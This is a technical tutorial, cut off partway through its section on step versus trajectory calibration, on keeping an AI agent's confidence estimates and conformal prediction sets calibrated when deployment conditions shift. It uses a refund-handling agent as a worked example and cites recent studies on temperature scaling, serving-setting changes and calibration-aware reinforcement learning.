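# Keeping an AI agent's uncertainty estimates calibrated when deployment conditions change

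## What calibrated confidence is, and what a change in conditions does to it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by reading a request, calling tools, and using what they return until it reaches a result. Many agents also report their confidence in that result, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the result is correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency of success, so that about 80% of the tasks rated 0.8 succeed. Developers check calibration on past cases and then rely on it for new ones. This is safe only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and in deployment they often do not. Customers and policies change, the vendor replaces the model, and the agent's own actions alter the cases it meets next.

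For example, an agent might handle refund requests for an online shop. In up to 20 steps, it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, sometimes asks for a photograph, and chooses one of four decisions: full refund, partial refund, store credit or refusal. The shop has a log of past requests with the correct decisions recorded by staff, and it keeps some of them out of training as a calibration set. The shop tolerates errors on 10% of requests. When the agent's confidence is too low, it can abstain and pass the request to staff.

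### Measuring confidence

Let c be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define perfect calibration as Pr(Y = 1 | c) = c for every value of c. No real system meets this exactly, so the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average size of the gap between Pr(Y = 1 | c) and c. Analysts estimate it by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size.

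Suppose the agent correctly decides 48 of 50 easy logged requests and 32 of 50 hard ones, or 80 of 100 overall. A forecast that gives every request a confidence of 0.8 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A second forecast gives the easy requests 0.9 and the hard ones 0.7. The true frequencies are 0.96 and 0.64, so this forecast is off by 0.06 in both groups and its ECE is 0.06. The first forecast has the better ECE even though it doesn't distinguish easy requests from hard ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are wrong.

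Other measures show the difference. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)², and lower is better. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance. The difference matters in practice when the shop lets the agent act only if its confidence is at or above a threshold. The answer rate is then the share of requests on which the agent acts, and the selective risk is the error rate among those requests.

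| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answer rate at threshold 0.8 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every request | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.9 if easy, 0.7 if hard | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.75 | 50% | 4% |

With the constant forecast, the shop can either let the agent decide no requests or let it decide all of them at twice the tolerated error rate. With the other forecast, the shop can automate half the requests and keep the error rate well below the 10% it tolerates.

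The Brier score puts the forecasts in the right order because it measures both calibration and how well a forecast separates easy from hard cases. Lin and colleagues recount a decomposition published by Murphy in 1973, in which the score equals a base-rate term, minus a term for that separation (resolution), plus a penalty for miscalibration (reliability). For the two-level forecast that is 0.16 − 0.0256 + 0.0036 = 0.138. The penalty is the part that labelled data can remove. If the shop replaces 0.9 with 0.96 and 0.7 with 0.64, the ECE on these requests falls to zero and their ranking doesn't change. Replacing values in this way doesn't help the constant forecast, because it gives every request the same confidence and so doesn't rank them.

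The measured ECE can be far below the true ECE, even when discrimination is good. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which an input x lies anywhere between 0 and 1, the event happens exactly when x is in the middle half, and the forecast stays near 0.5 but rises with x by a tiny total amount ε. Each forecast value then identifies x, which determines whether the event happens, so the true ECE is ½. But if the forecasts are sorted into two groups, below and above 0.5, the measured gap is only ε/4. They also prove that for forecasts that vary continuously, no upper bound on the true ECE can both hold for every distribution and shrink to zero as data accumulate. If the groups are fixed in advance, however, the true grouped ECE exceeds the measured one by at most √(2 log 20 / n) with 95% probability, which is about 0.24 for 100 independent requests and 0.024 for 10,000. So the 0.06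 in the table, which comes from 100 requests, shows only that the grouped ECE is below about 0.3 at that confidence level.

### Split conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the user first chooses an error rate α, and the method returns a set of answers large enough to contain the correct one at the rate 1 − α. How often the set contains the correct answer is called the coverage. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a model that is already trained and a separate calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a short recipe for it, which for the refund agent is as follows.

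1. Choose a score that is higher the worse an answer fits the request. A simple one is 1 minus the probability the model gives to that answer.
2. For each of the n calibration requests, compute the score of the decision that staff recorded as correct.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 this is the 90th.
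4. For a new request, keep every decision whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.70. The agent then keeps every decision that the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.55 to a full refund, 0.35 to a partial refund and 0.10 to the rest, the set contains both the full and the partial refund, which is a reason to ask the customer a question or call in staff. If the model gives 0.96 to a full refund, the set contains only that decision.

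The proof ranks the new request's score, computed for its correct decision, together with the 99 old ones. If nothing sets the new request apart, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places (leaving ties aside), so it falls in the first 90 with probability 90/100. The set contains the correct decision exactly when this happens. With fewer than nine calibration cases and a 10% error rate, the guarantee still holds but is uninformative, because the recipe calls for a place beyond the end of the list, which makes the threshold infinite and the set contain every decision.

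The assumption that nothing sets the new request apart is called exchangeability, which means that the calibration and deployment cases could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from one pool. The shop has to fix the score without using the calibration requests, because a model fits its own training cases better than new ones and the threshold would come out too low. Each case also has to be a whole request, because the steps inside a request depend on the steps before them, so exchangeability fails across them, as Lin and colleagues note. Confidence in a step also differs from confidence in a whole trajectory (the full sequence of actions and observations in a task).

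The argument does not assume a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random selections of answers, just large enough to reach the guaranteed coverage. So a useless system can attain that coverage, just as it can attain a low ECE.

The 90% is also an average over both calibration sets and customers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws with no tied scores, the coverage from one particular set of 99 cases follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A shop that happened to log an unusually easy month could have 85% coverage without knowing it. With 999 cases, the standard deviation drops to about 1 point. Coverage can also differ between groups of customers. If clothing makes up 80% of requests and its prediction sets have 95% coverage, while electronics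 makes up 20% with only 70% coverage, the total is 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90. The guarantee holds even though 30% of electronics requests get a set that omits the correct answer.

Selective risk can exceed 10% even when coverage is 90%. Suppose the agent acts only when the set contains a single decision, which happens on 50 requests in 100. If all ten misses are among those 50, the agent is wrong on 20% of the requests it decides.

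### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the calibration cases and the one that produces the deployment cases. Shift that develops over time is called drift. Under distribution shift, the ranking step of the proof fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. The amount of harm and the possible repairs depend on which part of the process has changed.

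| Change | What moves | What stays | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of requests | The correct decision for a given request | The shop starts to push electronics |
| Label shift | How often each decision is correct | What requests look like, given the correct decision | A wave of false claims |
| Changed relation (concept shift) | The correct decision for a given request | Often, the mix of requests | The return window shrinks from 30 days to 14 |
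| New model or serving setting | The agent's scores and actions | Requests and policy | The vendor updates the model, or engineers rewrite the prompt |
| Self-induced shift | What the agent meets as a result of its own behaviour | Possibly nothing | Customers learn which wording earns a refund |

Covariate shift is the easiest of these to reason about. If electronics grows from 20% of requests to 60%, while coverage stays at 95% for clothing and 70% for electronics, overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80%. The miss rate doubles even though the agent decides each request as it did before. Clothing, the easier group, made up a larger share of the calibration set than of the new requests, so the threshold was too low for the new mix. If the shop knows how the mix has changed, it can restore the guarantee by giving the old electronics cases more weight when it computes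 the threshold.

Confidence is affected in the same way, though some forecasts are affected more than others. If hard requests rise from half of the total to three quarters, accuracy drops to 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.72. The constant forecast of 0.8, which was perfectly calibrated before, is then 8 points too high. The corrected two-level forecast, 0.96 and 0.64, remains calibrated as long as the mix of requests within each level doesn't change. Discrimination therefore gives some protection against covariate shift, but ECE on the old data doesn't measure that protection.

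Under label shift, the same evidence supports a different probability. Suppose half of all claims are valid, and that 60% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones mention damage. A claim that mentions damage is then valid with probability 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Now suppose more invalid claims arrive, worded like the earlier invalid ones, until only 20% of claims are valid. A claim that mentions damage is now valid with probability 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43, so an agent that still reports 0.75 is badly overconfident.

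The shop may not be able to tell which shift it faces. In the example, the share of claims that mention damage falls from 40% to 28%. A covariate shift could produce the same fall, and then 0.75 would still be the right confidence. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. To tell the two apart, somebody has to check a sample of recent decisions or know from another source why the mix changed.

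When the relation between request and correct decision changes, old cases no longer show which decision is correct. A request made on day 20 that used to merit a refund now merits a refusal, and nothing in the request shows the change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which every probability p becomes 1 − p, so the old and new tasks directly conflict even though their inputs look the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in this relation the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. Reweighting the log will not help, so the shop needs to get new labels or tell the agent the new rule.

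Replacing the model changes how scores are produced, even if the customers and the policy stay the same. The 99 calibration scores came from the old model, so a threshold of 0.70 has no particular meaning on the new model's scale. For a single decision, recalibration is easy because the 99 stored requests can be run through the new model and the new scores sorted to reset the threshold. For a 20-step task it is harder, because the new agent will ask different questions and the log does not contain the replies. The success rate usually changes too, which causes something like label shift. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of what happens when a predictor of task success is moved to a new agent system, notes that the relationship between predicted confidence and actual outcomes changes whenever the outcome frequencies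 do.

Self-induced shift is the kind most specific to agents. If the agent starts asking for photographs, customers who cannot supply one drop out, and the requests that reach a decision no longer resemble those in the log. If the developers keep training the agent with reinforcement learning (rewarding trajectories that end well), it reaches states that the earlier version rarely visited. Existing confidence methods use hidden states, intermediate predictions or the course of the trajectory. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) calls it an open question how reliable these signals remain when the model and its trajectories shift.

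Some measurements show that calibration after a shift depends on the method, and that performance on the old data predicts it poorly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated confidence on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on others, a shift that voids the method's distribution-free guarantee. Its main method still reached an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. A variant built on those token probabilities did well on data like its calibration set, but did worse than the raw probabilities when the domain of mathematics changed.

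### Three kinds of guarantee

Split conformal prediction guarantees that, on average over cases, the correct answer to the next request falls outside the prediction set with probability at most α, if that request is drawn like the others. The guarantee does not account for time, and it no longer holds once the cases stop being exchangeable. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that even a minor drift is enough to break it, and that no guarantee about the next single case is possible for arbitrary sequences of cases. Fang (2026) proves a version of this impossibility in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*. The agent has to form its set before the correct answer is known, so an unforeseen shift at that moment can put the answer outside the set almost surely, unless the set is unbounded.

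A long-run average requires the share of misses over the whole deployment to approach α. It makes no assumptions about the sequence of requests, but it guarantees nothing about any single request. Methods that adjust the threshold after each outcome can achieve this. The best known is adaptive conformal inference. Fang states that its observed miss rate after T requests is at most α + (α + γ)/(γT), where γ is the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 21% after 100 requests and 11.1% after 1,000.

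*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the long-run guarantee does not exclude vacuous solutions. An agent could return all four decisions on nine of every ten requests and the empty set on the tenth, and its coverage would stay at 90% indefinitely. The long-run average can also hide bad stretches. If the agent misses 45 of its first 900 requests and 55 of the next 100, its miss rate over all 1,000 is exactly 10%. The software paper *conformalForecast* (2026) warns that neither validity averaged over cases nor long-run calibration implies coverage in every local window, or over a whole forecast path at once.

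Holding the long-run error rate too close to its target also distorts the prediction sets. Over 10,000 requests, a method with a true miss probability of exactly 10% each time makes about 1,000 errors, give or take 30, by chance alone. A rule that forces the count closer than that has to widen or narrow sets just to correct the tally. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) lets the observed rate deviate from its target by at most a constant times T^(−β) over T requests. If β is at most ½, a method can stay within this limit on every sequence and still match the rate at which split conformal prediction's errors accumulate on stable data. If β is larger, it can't do both, and its sets must keep departing from the correct ones.

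An anytime guarantee addresses a different problem, which is repeated checking. Suppose the shop's staff check the error rate every morning and will switch the agent off at the first alarming figure. Because the data determine when they act, a bound that holds only on one date fixed in advance does not protect them. An anytime guarantee holds at every moment of a deployment at once, with a stated probability. In Fang's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the running average of the true miss probability never rises above α. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 in 100 such deployments, on average, would never exceed α. Bounding the true miss probability is also stricter than bounding the observed miss rate, because a month with 10% observed misses may have had a true miss probability of 13% and good luck.

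Even so, a bad week barely changes a running average over months. Fang therefore gives a second procedure, for the average over the most recent requests. The extra caution this requires fades away if the window lengthens fast enough during deployment, but if the window stays at a fixed length, the sets remain larger than the 10% allowance alone would require.

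## Measuring how calibration falls on single decisions

Before launch, the shop can find out how well the refund agent's confidence will stay calibrated by testing the agent on each change the shop expects. An ordinary held-out sample can't show this, because it comes from the same log as the calibration set. The simplest case to test is a single decision, where the model reads one request and picks one answer from a fixed list.

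### One test set for each expected change

The shop needs a labelled test set for every change it thinks likely. It can build most of them from its log.

1. Set aside an ordinary sample as the baseline.
2. Draw one sample with 60% electronics instead of 20%, and another with more of the requests that staff refused. These imitate covariate shift and label shift, and they need no new labels.
3. If a policy change is coming, ask staff to decide a few hundred old requests again under the new rule.
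4. Collect requests that none of the four decisions fits, such as questions about a warranty. Also reorder and reword the decisions in the prompt, which should make no difference but often does.
5. Run the baseline sample again under every serving setting the engineers might switch to.

The shop then keeps the model and the conformal threshold as they will be in deployment, and records accuracy, ECE and coverage separately for each set, because an average can hide poor coverage in one of them. For example, coverage of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80 averages to the planned 0.90, but a shop that spends the winter in the third condition gets twice the misses it planned for. The shop records accuracy as well as ECE because even a useless model can have a low ECE.

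On small test sets, chance inflates ECE. If the shop sorts a perfectly calibrated forecast with values all near 0.8 into ten groups of 15 requests, the accuracy in a group will miss 0.8 by about 0.08 on average through chance alone, so the measured ECE will be near 0.08 when the true value is zero. With 120 requests per group, it is still about 0.03. The shop can find the chance level for its own test set by drawing random outcomes as if every stated confidence were right, computing the ECE, and repeating this many times. Coverage is less noisy. With 300 requests and a true coverage of 0.90, measured coverage is within about 3.4 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time.

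### Unfamiliar inputs

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind on two open Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Their prompt lists numbered options and ends with the words "Best answer: [", so the model only has to supply a number. The probabilities it gives to the possible numbers serve as its confidence. The baseline mixes four tasks: news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no reading questions and school science.

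The ten shifted test sets cover new domains, changed class frequencies, requests that fit none of the offered categories, and altered lists of options. In one set, the correct option is missing and every answer is wrong, so the averages cover the other nine. The table shows the averages and the results for six of those nine sets. Each cell gives the figure for the model as released, then the figure after fine-tuning and temperature scaling.

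| Test set | Accuracy, 0.6B (%) | ECE, 0.6B | Accuracy, 4B (%) | ECE, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3 → 78.5 | 0.178 → 0.018 | 91.1 → 91.4 | 0.084 → 0.038 |
| Banking requests, 77 intents | 18.4 → 19.2 | 0.472 → 0.108 | 55.4 → 56.3 | 0.400 → 0.128 |
| Financial news, 20 topics | 27.6 → 38.2 | 0.582 → 0.114 | 60.2 → 59.5 | 0.375 → 0.167 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43.4 → 46.5 | 0.346 → 0.095 | 71.0 → 71.3 | 0.260 → 0.077 |
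| News, class frequencies up to 100 to 1 | 78.0 → 89.0 | 0.187 → 0.048 | 86.3 → 87.4 | 0.134 → 0.049 |
| Half the requests fit no category | 68.0 → 71.5 | 0.189 → 0.153 | 86.8 → 86.2 | 0.119 → 0.066 |
| Near-duplicate option added | 59.3 → 69.3 | 0.278 → 0.077 | 89.7 → 89.1 | 0.095 → 0.075 |
| Average of nine shifted sets | 57.5 → 64.2 | 0.289 → 0.087 | 80.4 → 80.1 | 0.182 → 0.078 |

As released, the small model is right on 28% of the financial items with an ECE of 0.582. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 86%. The larger model does better everywhere, but its ECE still rises from 0.084 to 0.400 on banking requests. This rise isn't visible in its average ECE of 0.182 across the nine sets.

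In the row for skewed news classes, the small model is more accurate than on the baseline, but not because of the skew. As Saeed and colleagues point out, news topics are easier than the average of the four baseline tasks. Measuring the effect of the skew itself would require comparing the skewed news set with an ordinary news set. Likewise, the refund shop should compare an all-electronics sample under new conditions with the electronics requests in its log, not with the whole log.

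### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for overconfidence. The model gives each option k a raw score s_k and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(s_k / T), where T is the temperature, normally 1. A larger T pulls the probabilities closer together. A developer tries different values of T on labelled cases and keeps the one whose probabilities best fit the outcomes.

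Suppose the refund model gives its four decisions probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The top decision falls from 0.90 to 0.65 but still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change.

A single T can remove only the overconfidence typical of the cases used to fit it. If decisions with 0.90 confidence were right 65% of the time in the log, a T of about 2 corrects their confidence to 0.65. If such decisions are right only 50% of the time on electronics, 0.65 is still 15 points too high.

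The results of Saeed and colleagues fit this account. They first trained each model further (fine-tuning) on cases from the four baseline tasks, 2,000 for the small model and 1,000 for the larger, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. They then fitted T on 400 other baseline cases. Fine-tuning alone brought the average ECE under shift to 0.126 for both models, and adding temperature scaling lowered it to 0.087 and 0.078. The ECE stayed between 0.08 and 0.17 on the three new domains, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on the baseline. Ovadia and colleagues studied calibration under distribution shift in 2019, well before models of this kind existed.

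Before the repair, the small model's largest ECE was on financial topics. Afterwards, it was 0.153, on requests that fit no category, where ECE had improved very little. The ECEs near 0.07 on the altered option lists after the repair could be largely due to chance, because those sets hold only 153 to 204 items and all three training runs used the same items.

A model can still be too inaccurate to be useful after its ECE is repaired. On banking requests, the small model ends with an ECE of 0.108 and an accuracy of 19%. Its confidence is now low where its accuracy is low, which helps in deciding when to abstain, but even the most confident 5% of its decisions on the banking and financial sets are wrong 30–60% of the time. Labelled examples from the new domain would help much more. Li and Wagle, whose training recipe the study follows, included customer intents in their training data and reached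 55–60% accuracy on the same banking test with a model of the same size.

### Changed serving settings

Confidence can also shift when the requests and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only two serving settings. One was quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The other was temperature, used here as a setting that someone changes after calibration rather than as a way to repair it. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters at every combination of three precision levels and four temperatures.

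The refund agent shows how this breaks a conformal threshold. Its threshold of 0.70 keeps every decision with a probability of at least 0.30. At T = 1 the model gives 0.55 to a full refund, 0.35 to a partial refund and 0.05 to each of the other two, so the set contains both kinds of refund. An engineer lowers the temperature to 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The full refund rises to 0.70 and the partial refund falls to 0.28, just under the 0.30 cut-off. If the partial refund was correct, the set now misses it, although the model still ranks the decisions in the same order.

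Doula and Mühlhäuser deployed each model with 4-bit weights and T = 0.5. They calibrated the threshold first under those settings and then under each of the other eleven combinations. With a target of 0.90, average coverage across the eight models was as follows.

| Test | Same settings | Mean of the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, up to ten options) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
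| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a function on a phone) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

Calibration probably falls most on MMLU-Pro because the models are least confident there. Even when the settings match, a prediction set needs about seven options to reach 90% coverage, so many correct answers rank low and have small probabilities, which sharpening reduces further. On MobileActions, the test closest to an agent's work, a set contains about one option and the threshold rarely matters.

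An average can hide much worse coverage at individual temperatures. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit weights and averaged over all four deployment temperatures, the worst-case coverage of Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14 was 0.220. Coverage at T = 0.5 was 0.881, which alone contributes 0.220 to the average, so coverage at each of the other three temperatures must have been practically zero. The average prediction set held 0.222 labels, which means that most sets were empty. The likely explanation is that this model assigns its correct answers probabilities near 1 at a low temperature, so the threshold learned there is too high for any label to reach at a higher temperature.

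The experiments provide less evidence about quantization than about temperature. Most of the eleven mismatched settings differ from deployment in temperature, and many differ in both temperature and quantization, so an engineer can't use the drop to 0.639 to estimate the effect of moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights at an unchanged temperature. The mismatches also had no consistent order of severity, since the same kind lowered coverage for one model and raised it for another.

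### The maximum-threshold repair

When the settings for a request are unknown in advance, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating once under each combination of settings and using the largest resulting threshold for every request. This guarantees at least 90% coverage under each combination, because a larger threshold can only add answers to a set, so the final set contains every answer that the combination's own 90% threshold would have kept. Pooling the calibration cases from all twelve combinations guarantees coverage only for the mixture, not for each combination. With 4-bit weights and T = 0.5, pooling reached only 0.686 coverage on MMLU-Pro.

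The drawback is larger sets, and how much larger depends on where the model ends up running. On MMLU-Pro, with 4-bit weights and T = 0.5, the average set grew only from 7.1 options to 7.5, because that setting already needs one of the highest thresholds. Averaged over the four temperatures, the sets grew from 7.1 options to 8.9. Questions have about 9.5 options on average, so sets that large rule out almost nothing. On DBpedia-14, Gemma-2-2B's sets grew from 3.5 labels to 12.0 out of 14.

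The refund shop usually doesn't need the maximum threshold. If its engineers control the server, they can record the settings with every request and look up the threshold for those settings. The maximum threshold makes sense when a vendor switches between known settings without announcing it. It doesn't protect against a setting outside the known list or a change in the requests themselves.

### Why training for correct answers raises confidence

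Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, makes overconfidence worse. The model samples several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, regardless of the model's confidence, so a wrong refund made at 0.99 confidence gets the same reward as one made at 0.55.

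*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument precise for a single prompt. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so it is at its maximum when one correct response has all the probability. The paper states that every optimum has this form, which is too strong, because splitting all the probability among several correct responses earns just as much. Still, the reward does not penalise collapse onto one response. If confidence is the probability the model gives to its own response, the collapse pushes confidence towards 1. Because a model's scores change gradually between similar prompts, the near-certainty spreads to neighbouring prompts, where the same response may be wrong.

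While they trained Qwen3-8B in this way, its average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of the ECE from overconfident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

ECE alone can miss this deterioration. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that the same kind of training lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics from 0.54 to 0.40, because accuracy rose from 41% to 57%, closer to the model's already excessive confidence. On other kinds of questions, ECE stayed at about 0.50. The AUROC was 0.45 on mathematics and 0.50 elsewhere, so the model's stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

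Ma and colleagues prove that adding a reward for good calibration can conflict with the reward for correct responses. Confident responses tend to be correct more often, so training that favours correct responses also favours confident ones, while an overconfident model needs to become less confident. The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, so it doesn't account for how rising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. To address the conflict, Ma and colleagues have the model write its confidence after its solution and reward each part separately. They report that this kept accuracy level with ordinary training. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tried the method on the same base model and found accuracy 5 points lower than with ordinary training, so the method may not fully remove the conflict.

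### Does calibration training carry over?

The usual starting point for calibration-aware training is RLCR, which later methods refine. It subtracts the squared error (c − Y)² from the reward, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer at confidence 0.9 then receives a reward of 0.99, while a wrong answer receives −0.81 at confidence 0.9 and −0.04 at confidence 0.2.

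In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence twice. The model gives the first number before it reasons, and training compares it with the share of sampled answers to that problem that were correct (0.75 if six of eight were). The model gives the second number after it answers, and training compares it with whether that answer was right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then tested the second number on three sets of questions from other fields. Each table cell gives the smaller model's result first.

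| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78 / 82 | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38 / 58 | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63 / 57 | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5 / 5 | 0.789 / 0.942 | 0.296 / 0.399 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

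The calibration carries over fairly well to science and general knowledge. The mathematics row looks a little better than it should because Finlay and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same 1,000 problems they report results on. They didn't use the other three tests to choose versions.

CALIBER fails on SimpleQA. The smaller model answers about one question in twenty correctly, and an ECE of 0.296 suggests an average confidence of around 0.35. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.05, to match the success rate, would produce a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is much lower than CALIBER's 0.163 and 0.214. The confidence still ranks answers better than chance, so a few hundred labelled questions of this type would allow a large correction, provided someone notices that the questions have changed.

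The same experiments show the risk of auditing only on familiar data. One rival method, which states its confidence before reasoning, reached an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics with the larger model, almost the same as CALIBER. Its AUROC was 0.508, so it was giving nearly every problem about the same confidence, close to its 83% success rate. If it did the same on SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time, its ECE would be about 0.78, which is close to the measured 0.756. Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets of CALIBER's two confidence numbers. For the smaller model, this made no real difference to ECE on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028) but raised it from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA.

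Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer, and penalises high ratings of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. After training on mathematics, the average ECE on six unfamiliar tests was 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.5 after ordinary training. For Qwen2.5-7B, though, the AUROC was only 0.54. Its accuracy was 47%, so a constant confidence of 0.47 would have had a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than RL-ARC's 0.26. That model had mostly learned to be less confident overall. Qwen3-8B did learn something about individual questions, with an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.23.

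All these measurements come from open models, or models built on open designs, that have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger, and their errors may differ in size, but the arithmetic of a threshold that no longer matches its scores is the same for any model. Within this range, larger models did not always do better. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was better calibrated under shift than the small one, but on SimpleQA the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

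### Reading confidence from inside the model

Ni and colleagues' method, CoCal, trains a small separate network to predict whether a model's answers are correct, without changing the model's own training. The network uses hidden states, the internal activations the model produces while answering. The network learns from answers that reinforcement learning already generates and checks, including the many failures early in training. The idea that models contain usable information about their own correctness predates CoCal. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. When Ni and colleagues applied that method to Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 0.343 on mathematics and 0.531 on factual questions.

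Of the methods compared, CoCal transferred best from mathematics to factual questions. One version had an ECE of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on five sets of factual questions, while RLCR went from 0.105 to 0.354 and the method of Ma and colleagues from 0.139 to 0.483. Part of the reason may be that this version's training targets are lower than the model's actual accuracy. The target is the model's success rate on the question for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so on a question the model solves three times in four, the average target is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 instead of 0.75. On unfamiliar questions, such underestimates can cancel overconfidence. But a second version, trained only on whether each answer was correct, also did well. On three of the five factual sets (SQuAD, WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions), its ECEs were 0.074, 0.130 and 0.044, against 0.284, 0.345 and 0.354 for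 RLCR.

Discrimination worsened more, with the second version's AUROC falling from 0.896 on mathematics to 0.726 on factual questions. Asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.739, but it took ten times as much computation and had an ECE of 0.322. Lee and Lee's separate confidence predictor, which used a different design, did worse. It had an AUROC of 0.72 on mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 on unfamiliar tests, so training a separate predictor doesn't by itself ensure that confidence estimates stay useful on unfamiliar tests.

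CoCal also kept working after some changes to the model. When Ni and colleagues trained the network on answers from one stage of reinforcement learning and applied it to the model at another, the ECE on mathematics stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. CoCal became less reliable on later versions of a model trained with RLCR, probably because that method adds a passage of reasoning about confidence and so changes the hidden states. CoCal needs access to those states, so operators who reach their model through a vendor's interface and see only the text can't use it.

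## Why step-by-step confidence does not add up to confidence in the task

The refund agent takes up to 20 steps on a request, and the shop wants to know how likely the final decision is to be right. Multiplying the agent's stated confidence in each step can give an estimate that is far off, even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated.

### Two kinds of calibration

Let Y_t be 1 if step t achieves its own goal, such as finding the right order, and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_t be the confidence in that step. Lin and colleagues define step calibration as Pr(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p for every value p, the same condition as for a single decision. Trajectory calibration applies to forecasts of the final outcome based on the history so far. Of all runs that reach step t with a forecast of r, a fraction r must succeed. This must hold at each t separately, because otherwise overconfidence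 late in a run could cancel underconfidence at the start.

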